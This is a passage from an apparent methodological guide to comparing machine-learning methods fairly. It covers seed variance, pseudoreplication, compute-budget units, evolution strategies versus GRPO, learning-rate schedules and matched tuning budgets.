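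The formula describes the mean of one method. When two methods share a split or a seed, luck that affects both equally cancels in the difference between their scores, but luck that favours one of them averages out only over more splits and seeds. Each row of the ten-score table has a new split and a new seed, so tuning is the main thing a method's five runs might still share.

### Runs that share a history

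Researchers often save computing time by starting several runs from the same partly trained model. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) estimated the noise in its results by training one model for 90 per cent of the planned time and finishing it three times with different data. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. This probably understates the variation between complete runs, because Summers and Dinneen found that runs differ less in final accuracy when they diverge later in training.

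Using the same pretrained model for every run can hide more of the variation between runs. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language models on artificial statements about the positions of cities, changing only the initial weights and the data order. All the models reached a loss within a band of 5 per cent. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, and accuracy on combinations of cities that the fine-tuning had not covered ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

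They also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each. Each model's results mostly stayed close to its usual level, except for models near the boundary between success and failure. Fourteen runs from one pretrained model are therefore good evidence about fine-tuning that model, but they count as only one run for a claim about the pretraining method. The models were tiny and the task artificial, so the size of the effect in ordinary language models remains open. Bouthillier and colleagues could not have detected this effect, because in both of their language tasks they always started from the same pretrained model and randomly reinitialized only the final classifier's weights.

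### Scores with two peaks

In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) studied an agent with 35 billion parameters that operates web pages from screenshots. In one task, they trained it to click a filter for remote jobs on a copy of a job site. Five training seeds gave success rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. An earlier draft had reported no successes in 14 attempts and concluded that this kind of training could not teach the skill. They withdrew that claim after repeating the training.

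The mean of the five scores is 0.53, but no run scored close to that. Over ten runs, the scores clustered around 0.09 and 0.80, as if training either worked or failed. A test for more than one peak gave p = 0.07, so the ten runs suggest two peaks but don't establish them. For scores like these, a list of all runs, or the proportion that failed, is more informative than a mean and standard deviation.

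Pretraining can produce the same pattern. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) attributes sudden jumps in ability between model sizes to scores that cluster around several values across seeds. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models of the same size may solve a task reliably or fail entirely depending on the seed, and larger models succeed more often. A new method could therefore raise the average score by making more runs succeed, without improving the successful models.

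Sahu and Pandey also trained the agent on every combination of three batches of data and eight seeds. On the remote-jobs task, the batch accounted for 48 per cent of the variance and the seed for about 10 per cent, with most of the rest left over as run-to-run variation. They conclude that the training seed matters little. But the 10 per cent measures only whether a given seed does well on all three batches, which there is little reason to expect. Yang and Park found that initial weights that had done well with one data order did no better than others with new orders. If a seed works with one batch and fails with another, the difference is counted as leftover variation and cannot be separated from GPU noise, because each combination was trained only once.

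A better-supported lesson is that how the data are drawn affects how much results vary. When Sahu and Pandey subsampled one batch instead of collecting separate batches, the standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.18 and there were no more failed runs.

The evidence is limited in other ways too. The five scores come from 21 screenshots of six attempts at the task, and three batches give only a rough estimate of how much batches vary. The paper comes from two companies, Cabal AI and Para AI, and its test environments and training system are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

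Results for other agents vary far less between seeds. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) retrained three methods for agents that look up documents before answering a question, using five seeds for each. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the standard deviations were 0.007 to 0.008. These researchers also work at a company, Kuaishou, and one of the three methods was their own. Still, the contrast suggests that researchers should measure the spread on their own task instead of borrowing a figure from another paper.

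### Five runs with 100 episodes are five runs

Suppose a researcher trains an agent with five seeds and tests each trained agent on 100 episodes (attempts at the task). The experiment yields 500 outcomes but only five runs. Treating the 500 outcomes as independent is called pseudoreplication. An agent that trained badly will fail in most of its 100 episodes, but those failures are evidence of only one bad run.

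Sahu and Pandey warn against this error in choosing test screenshots but make a version of it themselves. They calculate a 95 per cent interval of 0.44 to 0.63 for the mean success rate by pooling 105 outcomes from five runs on the same 21 screenshots. Treating each run as one observation gives a standard deviation of 0.39 and a standard error of 0.17. The usual 95 per cent interval for five observations then extends from 0.05 to just above 1, which is impossible for a success rate. That formula is poorly suited to scores with two peaks, but the width of the interval shows that little can be learned about the mean from five such runs.

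The size of the error depends on how the variation divides between runs and episodes. Let σ_r² be the variance of the true success rate between runs, and σ_e² the variance of a single outcome within a run. With R runs and m separate episodes for each, the variance of the overall mean is

(σ_r² + σ_e²/m)/R.

Adding episodes shrinks only the second term, while adding runs shrinks both. For example, if the average success rate is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, then σ_r² is 0.01 and σ_e² is about 0.23.

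| Runs | Episodes per run | Standard error of the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 |

Treating the 500 outcomes in the second row as independent would give 2.2 points, less than half the correct figure. Going from 10 to 100 episodes is clearly worthwhile. Beyond that, doubling the number of runs helps more than increasing the episodes tenfold. The two terms are equal when m = σ_e²/σ_r², which is 23 episodes here.

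If a run costs c_r and an episode c_e, the most efficient number of episodes per run is

m = (σ_e/σ_r)√(c_r/c_e).

When training costs 400 times as much as one test episode, this gives about 96.

Sometimes the trained models barely differ in quality, and most of the spread in their scores comes from the limited size of the test set. After full training on CIFAR-10, Jordan found a standard deviation of 0.15 points on the 10,000 test images but estimated only about 0.03 points for accuracy on all images of that kind. More test images would remove most of that spread. After only four passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, while chance errors on individual images could explain a standard deviation of just 0.22. Those models did differ in quality, so more runs would help more than more test images. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, the standard deviations were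 0.006 to 0.015 on the six test sets with more than 2,000 questions each, and 0.022 to 0.028 on a set of 125.

If every run uses the same test cases, the formula needs another term for the chance involved in which cases were chosen. This term shrinks as m grows, but not as R grows. It matters in research on reasoning models, where popular mathematics tests have only 30 or 40 questions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine already trained models on such tests 20 times each. The seed affected only the random choice of words in the models' answers, not their training, yet the scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points.

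Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. They used ten to re-examine models that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The developers of three of these models, called Open-RS, had reported large gains. On a 30-question test, the three averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 per cent, against 28.7 for the model they started from. Of the reinforcement-learning methods applied to that model, only DeepScaleR gave significant improvements across the benchmarks.

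These repetitions measure how well particular trained models do on particular questions. Ten sets of answers from one model still count as one run of its training method, so they cannot show whether a second training run would do as well. They also do not reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. At 30 per cent accuracy, a random choice of 30 questions can contribute a standard error of up to 8 points, however many times the model answers them.

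The number of independent runs therefore depends on what the researcher repeated and what the claim is about.

| What the researcher repeated | Independent runs of the method |
|---|---|
| Five complete trainings, 100 test episodes each | 5 |
| Ten sets of answers from one trained model | 1 |
| Scores at several points during one training | 1 |
| Three endings of one nearly finished training | 1 |
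| 14 fine-tunings of one pretrained model | 14 for fine-tuning that model, 1 for the pretraining method |

### Why a seed is not a setting

Picking the best-scoring of many seeds, as one would pick a learning rate, may barely improve results on new data. On CIFAR-10, the luckiest seeds Jordan found made over 10% fewer errors than the average run, but almost none of that advantage carried over to other test images.

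Selecting seeds by their scores can easily make equal methods look different. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For method A in the ten-score table, which has a standard deviation of 1.65 points, that is 1.9 points, more than B's lead of 1.1. Comparing the best of five runs of one method with a single run of another would on average favour the first even if the methods were identical.

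A seed that works well in one program can't be expected to work well in another, because the same number gives different initial weights in a network of another shape and may give a different model after a software update.

Some runs do produce better models, as with the larger BERT model or the pretrained models of Yang and Park. It is then reasonable to train several models and keep the best, provided that the researcher chooses by validation score and treats the selection as part of the learning method. If the method trains five models and keeps one, the five runs together yield one score, and the researcher must repeat all five to estimate the method's variation. The baseline must get the same number of runs and the same selection by validation score.

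Tuning can favour particular seeds too. Settings that did best with one set of initial weights and one data order may have done so partly because they suit that combination. The final runs should therefore use different seeds from the tuning runs.

The researcher can prevent most of these problems by writing down the seeds before the first final run and reporting every result. The same plan should include a rule for failed runs. A power cut is a good reason to repeat a run with the same seed, but a run in which training collapsed is a result of the method. Leaving out the 0.00 from Sahu and Pandey's five scores would raise their mean from 0.53 to 0.67 and hide that training sometimes fails completely.

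## Compute budgets: generations, steps, evaluations or wall-clock time

The plan should also set a budget, which is the amount of a resource that each run may use. A and B can have different budgets even if each gets five runs of 10,000 steps. If a training step takes B 1.5 times as long as A, B gets 1.5 times as much computing time, which could explain some or all of its 1.1-point lead. Training A for 15,000 steps would show how much of the lead is due to the extra time.

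Two methods given the same amount of one resource usually use different amounts of others, so the choice of budget unit can decide which method wins. In gradient-based training, each step adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest on a batch of examples. In population-based methods, each generation consists of scoring every candidate in a population and using the scores to form the next population. Scoring one candidate once is called a fitness evaluation.

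| Unit | What it holds equal | What it hides | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations | Cycles of scoring and renewal | Population size, extra evaluations within a cycle | How much does a population method improve per cycle? |
| Gradient steps | Updates to the weights | Batch size, cost of each update | Which method gains most from each update? |
| Fitness evaluations | Number of scorings | Cost of each scoring, work between scorings | Which method is best when scoring is the expensive part? |
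| Training examples or tokens | Amount of data processed | Computation per token, repeated use of the same data | Which method learns most from a given amount of data? |
| Arithmetic operations | Calculated computing work | Memory access, communication, idle processors | Which method needs the least computation? |
| Wall-clock time | Elapsed time | Number of devices, quality of the software | Which method finishes first on this hardware? |
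| Money | Total spending | Discounts and later price changes | Which method is cheapest today? |

The best unit depends on what is scarce. If every evaluation requires making a new compound in a laboratory, computing costs hardly matter and the researcher should count evaluations. A company that rents its computers will care more about money. Because prices change, a paper should also report device-hours or tokens so that readers can work out the cost at current rates.

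### Converting updates into computing time

A forward pass runs a batch of examples through the network to produce its outputs. Each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token (a word or part of a word), so a network with P weights needs about 2P operations per token. The backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the error. It needs about 4P operations per token, because it computes one set of gradients for the weights and another to carry the error back through the layers. A gradient step includes both passes, so it takes about 6P operations per token, as many as three forward passes. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses these figures to put training methods for language models on a common scale.

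A population method that uses no gradients and has a population of 30 needs 30 forward passes per generation if each candidate processes one batch. If a researcher allows each method 100 updates, the population method gets 3,000 passes and the gradient method gets 300, a tenfold difference in compute for the same number of updates.

Comparing methods by wall-clock time gives yet another result, which depends on the number of devices. Suppose a forward pass takes one second and each method may run for 300 seconds.

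| Devices | Generations | Gradient steps, batch kept on one device | Gradient steps, batch divided perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | about 300 | 100 | 3,000 |

With 30 devices, each device can score one candidate, so a generation takes about one second plus a little communication time. If the gradient method keeps its whole batch on one device, the other 29 go unused, and the population method gets three times as many updates. If the batch divides perfectly across the devices, the gradient method again gets ten times as many. Real training usually falls between the last two columns, because the devices have to exchange gradients after every step and work less efficiently on small pieces of a batch.

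Elapsed time also leaves out how many devices a run reserves. Thirty devices reserved for 300 seconds amount to 9,000 device-seconds, whether or not they are all busy. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) therefore reports both that one run took 5.71 hours and that it reserved eight GPUs, or 45.7 GPU-hours in all.

The factor of three is only an approximation. *EvE* (2026), which compares a population-based optimiser with the standard gradient method Adam, uses a measured value instead. The program times each backward pass and divides that time by the average time of a forward pass in the same run. This counts both methods' gradient computations at the ratio that applies to that network and machine.

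### Generation limits

In *Maximum number of generations as a stopping criterion considered harmful*, Ravber, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared seven evolutionary algorithms on 36 standard problems and one real-world problem. They tested four stopping criteria, each with several settings, and ranked the algorithms using a chess rating system, with each comparison of two algorithms treated as a game.

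Changing the stopping criterion produced statistically significant changes in the ranking. In one case, an algorithm used 50 times more evaluations in a single generation, which gave it a large advantage under a generation limit. This can happen when an algorithm tries many variants of each candidate before the generation ends. With a population of 100 and a limit of 1,000 generations, an algorithm that scores each candidate once makes 100,000 evaluations, while one that uses 50 times as many makes 5 million.

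This finding is a strong argument against studies that still compare different algorithms by generations. Ravber and colleagues go too far in concluding that it puts the validity of most published work in question, because many studies already limit evaluations instead. *Stop Criterion*, a 2005 account of a genetic algorithm, sets a limit of 300,000 evaluations because different operators can need very different numbers of evaluations per generation. By 2021, equal numbers of evaluations were standard practice, according to *How Does the Number of Objective Function Evaluations Impact Our Understanding* (2021). In *Performance Comparison of Single-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms Implemented in Different Frameworks* (2025), however, Ravber, Šmid and colleagues still name differences in stopping criteria among the obstacles to fair comparison.

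### When evaluations differ in cost

Counting evaluations works well when each one takes about the same amount of compute. This is not the case in a newer kind of evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly edits a program and an evaluator scores each version. The prompt contains the current program and some earlier ones, so it grows during the search. The usual control is independent sampling, in which the model writes a new program each time and is given only the task.

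Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed the logs of 600 runs, covering three evolutionary methods and five tasks with 40 seeds for each pairing. The evolutionary methods used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per evaluated program, while independent sampling used 4,000 to 6,000. With equal numbers of evaluated programs, the evolutionary methods therefore used about six times as many tokens. Even among the evolutionary methods, one used 1.9 times as many tokens as another on the same task.

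At equal token counts, evolution led independent sampling by 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 pairings and trailed slightly in one. In the other three, all on a geometry problem about placing points, it led by 23 to 28 per cent. According to the abstract, the typical lead largely vanishes once token budgets are matched and faulty scores are removed, but removing the faulty scores mattered much more. On one scheduling task, the winning program had scored five times as high as sampling by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. When Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, evolution's lead on that task fell to 2 per cent. Across all 15 pairings, with these programs excluded, evolution led by an average of 9 per cent at equal numbers of programs and 7 per cent at equal token counts.

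The sixfold difference in tokens had little effect because independent sampling had almost stopped improving. The last doubling of the sample count raised its best score by 0 to 3.6 per cent, depending on the task. An unequal budget distorts a comparison most when scores are still rising steeply. Evolution was still improving at the largest budget tested, so its lead might grow with more tokens.

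### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether a population method can fine-tune large language models better than reinforcement learning does. The population method, evolution strategies (ES), makes N copies of a model and adds random noise to all the weights of each copy. The copies answer training questions and receive a score. ES then updates the original weights θ by

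θ ← θ + (α/N)(z₁ε₁ + … + z_Nε_N),

where α sets the size of the update, ε is the noise in a copy, and z is how far that copy scored above or below average, in standard deviations. The weights thus move towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt.

ES is usually compared with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model generates several answers to each question, and gradient steps make the better-than-average answers more likely. ES needs only forward passes, whereas GRPO also needs a backward pass. Many versions of GRPO add a forward pass through a frozen copy of the original model to limit how far the trained model drifts from it.

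*Neural Thickets* (2026) counts 2P operations per token for ES and 8P for GRPO. One GRPO answer therefore takes as much computation as four ES answers of the same length. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also trains a second network to predict rewards and needs 14P. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* instead counts generating answers separately from the training pass and arrives at 10P for GRPO, or 12P if the program recomputes some probabilities. Because conventions vary, a claim of equal operations is clear only if the paper states which passes it counts.

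Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) started the dispute in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* by comparing methods on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. ES ran for 500 updates with a population of 30, and reinforcement learning stopped after the same total number of answers. On average, ES raised accuracy by 36.4 points, GRPO by about 21 and PPO by 18.

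This budget did not favour ES. Counting answers leaves out the backward pass, so GRPO used about four times as many operations as ES if their answers were equally long. Qiu and colleagues also tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model, but used one set throughout for ES. Neither difference can explain why ES won.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), using the same ES program but a different GRPO program, with equal batch sizes and numbers of answers for both methods. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight pairings of model and task, mostly by 3 or 4 points. Two of the models were also used in the earlier Countdown experiment, so their accuracies (in per cent) can be compared directly.

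| Model | ES, Qiu | GRPO, Qiu | ES, Abdi | GRPO, Abdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3 | 14.8 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The GRPO figures from Qiu and colleagues are the better of two versions. On the Llama model, the two studies' ES results differ by less than 2 points, but GRPO's accuracy is more than twice as high in the second study. The most likely explanation is that GRPO worked poorly in the first study, and Abdi and colleagues suggest its implementation or settings as possible causes. They also mention differences in evaluation. They report the highest validation scores during training, which tend to overstate accuracy, but they do this for both GRPO and ES. A comparison with matched budgets can therefore still be misleading if the baseline is badly run.

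Abdi and colleagues call the compute requirements comparable because both methods peaked after similar numbers of updates on every task except Countdown. But counting updates also leaves out the difference in compute per update. With equal numbers of answers per update, GRPO needs several times as many operations.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, report that ES matches or exceeds GRPO on four tasks. GRPO made 80 updates, each with about 63 questions and 8 answers per question, or 40,320 answers in all. ES made 100 updates, with 30 copies answering 200 questions each, or 600,000 answers. An appendix converts these to operations:

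- GRPO: 8 × 40,320 × PL = 322,560 PL
- ES: 2 × 600,000 × PL = 1,200,000 PL

Here L is the average length of an answer in tokens. ES used 3.7 times as many operations as GRPO, although their numbers of updates were similar. It scored higher on three tasks, by 0.6, 0.6 and 3.6 points, and 6.8 points lower on chemistry questions. After 300 updates it scored higher on all four, but by then it had used 11 times as many operations. With as many operations as GRPO, ES could have made only 27 updates, so these results do not show that ES matches GRPO at equal compute.

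In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) matched the number of operations by using 32 noisy copies for ES and 8 answers per question for GRPO. They fine-tuned three models on school mathematics and a fourth on harder problems. On average, GRPO improved the accuracy of a single answer more than ES did. ES did better when a model had 16 or 32 attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer. After training on the school problems, GRPO did worse than the original model with both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons.

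The next table shows how much compute ES used relative to GRPO in each study. The operation counts in the first two rows assume equally long answers and a compute ratio of four.

| Study | What the study matched | Answers, ES ÷ GRPO | Operations, ES ÷ GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Total answers | 1 | 0.25 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Answers per update | 1 per update | 0.25 per update |
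| Hoy and colleagues | Updates, roughly | 15 | 3.7 |
| *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | Updates | 4.7 | about 0.8 |
| Ba and colleagues | Operations | 4 | 1 |

In the fourth row, ES uses far more answers than GRPO but slightly fewer operations, because GRPO's answers were longer and each token took five times as many operations. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) also found that agents trained with GRPO often needed longer attempts at a Sudoku task, which further increased GRPO's compute. Researchers should therefore count the tokens each method processed instead of assuming equal lengths.

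The evidence on operation counts favours GRPO for a user who wants one good answer, and ES for a user who can check many. Wall-clock comparisons remain scarce. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* could not compare times because the project had recorded them only for GRPO. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) cites earlier work by Korotyshova and colleagues in which an evolutionary method matched GRPO's mathematics scores in much less time. But that method first trained small add-on layers by ordinary supervised learning and then evolved only a few numbers in them, so the result provides little evidence about ES on a whole model. For agents, operation counts can also miss much of the running time, because they usually leave out the time the simulated environment takes to respond.

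### What to include in wall-clock time

Wall-clock time has the advantage of including everything that slows a method down, such as memory access and communication between devices. But Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) warn in *No Train No Gain* that it can vary between runs on the same machine, for example because of background processes or a change in the processor's clock rate. Researchers on a shared cluster may also get different types of GPU for different runs.

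They propose reference system time as a remedy. The researcher chooses one reference machine and measures the average time per training iteration there, over 1,000 iterations. The budget that a run has used is then

number of iterations × time per iteration on the reference machine.

If an iteration takes 0.5 seconds on the reference machine, 20,000 iterations count as 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours, wherever the run took place. A method is therefore no longer at a disadvantage if it ran on a slow node in the cluster. The result still depends on the choice of reference machine, since another GPU may speed up one method more than the other. If iterations become slower during training, as they do when a method enlarges its network, the researcher has to time each stage separately.

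The researcher also has to decide when timing starts. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) starts timing when the training data are in memory and stops when the model is ready for use. The measured time includes the software's one-time start-up for the baselines but not for the new method, because the new method trains in milliseconds and start-up takes 0.2 to 0.9 seconds.

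Start-up adds little to the time of baselines that train for hours, but it makes up most of the new method's time if a user trains only one model. The time without start-up suits a user who trains many models in succession. Reporting times with and without start-up would let readers choose between them.

### Why the learning-rate schedule must end at the budget

The learning rate determines how far each gradient step moves the weights. Most training programs lower it during a run. Large steps make fast progress at first but later keep overshooting the best nearby weights, so a network often reaches its best score only when the steps have become very small. A model 10 hours into a 20-hour schedule will usually score worse than one trained by the same method on a complete 10-hour schedule.

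A wall-clock comparison can make a new method look faster than it is if the baseline's learning-rate schedule doesn't fit the time budget. Suppose a baseline and a new method both train for 10,000 iterations and finish with 80 per cent accuracy, the baseline after ten hours and the new method after eight. At eight hours the baseline had reached only 77 per cent, so the researcher might report a 3-point lead at that time, or a 20 per cent saving in time. But the baseline's learning rate was still falling then. With a schedule of 8,000 iterations, it might have reached 79.8 per cent in the same eight hours.

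Kaddour and colleagues found such comparisons in the original papers on four of the six "efficient" training methods that they retested. Their rule is to lower the learning rate as a function of the same unit that defines the budget. A simple version is

η = η₀(1 − u/U),

where η₀ is the initial learning rate, u is the amount spent so far and U is the whole budget. If the budget is in hours, u and U must be in hours too. The same applies to any other setting that changes during training, such as a gradually increasing rate of skipped layers.

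Under this rule, they trained two kinds of language model with budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours of reference system time. They conclude that at 24 hours, none of the methods improved on the ordinary baseline in the tasks that followed pretraining. The experiments date from 2023 and used small models on a single GPU, so the results do not establish how these methods would perform in large training projects today. The scheduling error they describe, however, can occur at any scale.

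Under the rule, the researcher comparing methods A and B must choose the budget before training. Stopping all ten runs early because computing time has run out would favour the method that depends less on the end of its schedule.

### Best score for a fixed cost, or lowest cost for a fixed score

In the comparisons so far, each method has the same budget and the one with the better score wins. A researcher can also fix a target score and compare the budgets the methods need to reach it. Piotrowski, Napiorkowski and Piotrowska (2023), in *Choice of benchmark optimization problems does matter*, describe both designs in competitions between evolutionary algorithms. Qiu and colleagues report that ES had higher accuracy at the end of the budget and, in most cases, needed less than 20 per cent of the answers to reach the level reinforcement learning attained.

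A fixed target suits an application that needs no more than a certain quality. Many speed contests use one, and the results are easy to interpret, such as "half the time". If the learning rate falls during training, however, a model partway through a long run can differ from the final model of a shorter planned run. Each budget then needs its own run, and the researcher can't read the time or compute needed to reach the target from the middle of a longer one. ES in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues used a constant update size, so stopping it early gives the same model as planning a shorter run.

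Some runs may never reach the target, and leaving them out rewards unreliable methods. Suppose that one method reaches the target after 200, 300 and 400 evaluations in three runs, but fails in two others that stop at 1,000. Another method always needs 600. Averaging only the successful runs gives 300 for the first method and makes it look twice as fast. The expected running time, a standard measure in evolutionary computation, includes the failures:

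total evaluations in all runs ÷ number of successful runs.

For the first method this is 2,900/3, or about 967, and for the second it is 600. *Comparison tables* (The BBOBies, 2010) used expected running time to compare more than 30 algorithms on 24 test functions. By contrast, one table in *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026), a paper on solving puzzles with neural networks, averages the number of model evaluations over solved puzzles only. A method could do well on that figure by solving just the easy puzzles. The paper's main measure is total operations per puzzle, because one evaluation can take many more operations in one network than in another.

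### Why one budget may not be enough

Layer stacking, one of the methods Kaddour and colleagues tested, starts with a small network and later doubles its depth by copying the layers, so early iterations take less compute. The table shows average scores for following written instructions after pretraining the language model T5, with three seeds per entry.

| Budget | Baseline | Layer stacking |
|---|---|---|
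| 6 hours | 34.2 | 38.9 |
| 12 hours | 38.3 | 39.2 |
| 24 hours | 39.5 | 38.9 |

The two curves cross between 12 and 24 hours. A paper that used only the 6-hour budget would report a gain of 4.7 points, while one that used only the 24-hour budget would report a loss of 0.6. If the score is fixed instead of the budget, the result depends on the target in the same way. Layer stacking reaches a score of 38 within 6 hours, and the baseline needs longer. For a target of 39.4, the baseline reaches it with the 24-hour budget, but layer stacking does not reach it with any of the three budgets.

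A method whose early iterations take little compute can also trail at first and lead later. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, layer stacking with the model BERT trailed the baseline by 0.3 points at 6 hours and led by 1.1 at 24. That lead is uncertain, because the baseline's three runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The ranking also changed in the chemistry results of Hoy and colleagues, where ES scored 68.1 per cent after 100 updates, below GRPO's 74.9, and 76.5 after 300.

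*Flow Reasoning Models* therefore plots accuracy against compute for each method instead of giving a single ratio. Comparing the curves shows whether the lead is growing or shrinking at the largest budget, which matters to anyone who plans to train for longer.

In a small experiment, testing at more budgets leaves less computing time for repeated runs. Adding runs at a half and a quarter of the full budget increases the computing time for each split by 75 per cent. The time for the ten runs of A and B would then cover only two complete splits instead of five. When computing time is this limited, the researcher will usually do better to keep all five splits at the budget that users of the method are likely to have, and claim an advantage only at that budget.

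## Tuning budgets: giving the baseline the same search

Methods may have received different amounts of tuning even when their final runs have the same budget. Suppose the researcher found method B's settings by trying 50 combinations but took method A's from an old paper. B could then win only because of the longer search, even if the final runs used the same splits, seeds and computing time.

A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. Let a trial be one training run with a randomly chosen combination of settings, and suppose that the trials of both methods score evenly between 70 and 80. The best of n trials then averages

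70 + 10n/(n + 1).

This gives 78.3 for 5 trials and 79.8 for 50, a gap of 1.5 points between identical methods. B's lead in the ten-score table is 1.1 points, and giving B 17 trials and A only 5 would be enough to produce it.

The calculation assumes that scores differ only because of the settings. An advantage from better settings, unlike one from a lucky seed, remains when the researcher retrains with new seeds, so extra final runs measure it more precisely but don't remove it.

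### The expected best score after n trials

Real scores rarely spread evenly, but a researcher can estimate the same quantity from trials that have already finished. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, start from the probability F(v) that one random trial scores v or less. All n trials score v or less with probability F(v)ⁿ. If the researcher has N finished trials and sorts their scores from v₁, the lowest, to v_N, the estimated probability of scoring v_i or less is i/N. The expected best of n trials is then the sum, over all N scores, of

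v_i × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ].

For example, if four trials score 70, 74, 76 and 80, the weights for n = 2 are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best score is 77.0. The formula needs no further training, but it assumes independent random trials, so it does not apply to a search that uses earlier results to pick the next settings.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. It includes pairs in which the same trial appears twice, and a repeated trial adds nothing. Averaging the best score over the six pairs of different trials gives 77.7. In general, the unbiased version gives v_i the weight

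C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The bias can make the weaker method look better. In simulations based on real tuning results with 25 trials per method, the original formula on average ranked the weaker of two text classifiers first once n reached 20. Tang and colleagues also tested the common practice of computing error bars by resampling the finished trials. With 50 trials, 95 per cent intervals computed this way contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time at n = 20.

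To compare methods, the researcher plots the expected best validation score against the number of trials, with one curve per method. If trials differ in cost, *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) recommends multiplying the number of trials by their average cost. The same paper derives confidence bands that hold for the whole curve without assumptions about how the scores are distributed. But these bands need many trials. In one example in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), bands built from 48 trials provided no useful limits beyond 8 trials on the horizontal axis. That paper obtains narrower bands by assuming a particular shape for the scores near the best settings.

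Dodge and colleagues plotted such curves for two methods of sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 trials, and a neural network did better with more. After 50 trials each, the best score was 39.8 per cent for logistic regression and 40.5 per cent for the network. But a trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the network on a GPU, so logistic regression could complete all 50 trials in the time the network needed for two.

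### What to make equal

Users differ in how much they can tune, so no single rule for setting tuning budgets makes every comparison fair. Researchers should choose the rule that matches the claim they want to make.

| What both methods receive | Claim it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of trials | B is better after n trials of each method | One method's trials may cost more |
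| The same compute for tuning | B is better for users with this much compute for tuning | The result depends on hardware and software |
| Equally well-chosen search ranges | B is better when experts tune both methods | Nobody can measure expertise exactly |
| Their published settings | B's published recipe is better than A's | One recipe may come from a more similar task |
| One configuration for all tasks | B is better on tasks that users do not tune for | It hides what tuning could achieve |

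It is easy to check that two methods got the same number of trials, but one may still have been given a worse range to search. If training fails in half of A's range, about 25 of its 50 trials are wasted. Dodge and colleagues note that researchers often know good ranges for popular methods, and that no one can measure how much earlier experience went into choosing those ranges. The inventor of a new method has a similar advantage when tuning it.

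Comparing A with published settings to B with tuned settings supports none of the claims in the table. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) for language models, also warns against the opposite mistake of giving a new method the settings that suit the baseline.

A researcher who cannot make the searches equal should give the baseline the larger budget. As Dodge and colleagues point out, if a method wins with the smaller budget, more tuning would not have changed the result. So if the new method still wins, tuning effort does not explain its lead. A win for the baseline, however, could come from either the method or the extra tuning.

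Methods with more settings are harder to tune. Suppose training succeeds only if every setting lies in the best third of its range. With three settings, one random trial in 27 succeeds, and 50 trials have an 85 per cent chance of at least one success. With five settings, one trial in 243 succeeds, and the chance falls to 19 per cent.

The researcher should give both methods the same total number of trials, even if one has more settings to tune, because users of that method will have the same difficulty tuning it. Allowing ten trials per setting would reward a method for having more settings. The developer can fix some settings at recommended values before the search, but those values then become part of the method being tested.

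Some new methods also contain the baseline as a special case. For example, the optimiser MARS becomes the standard optimiser AdamW when one setting is zero, as Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*. With an unlimited search, MARS could never have a worse validation score than AdamW, so comparing them means little without a stated tuning budget.

### Claimed speedups against a tuned baseline

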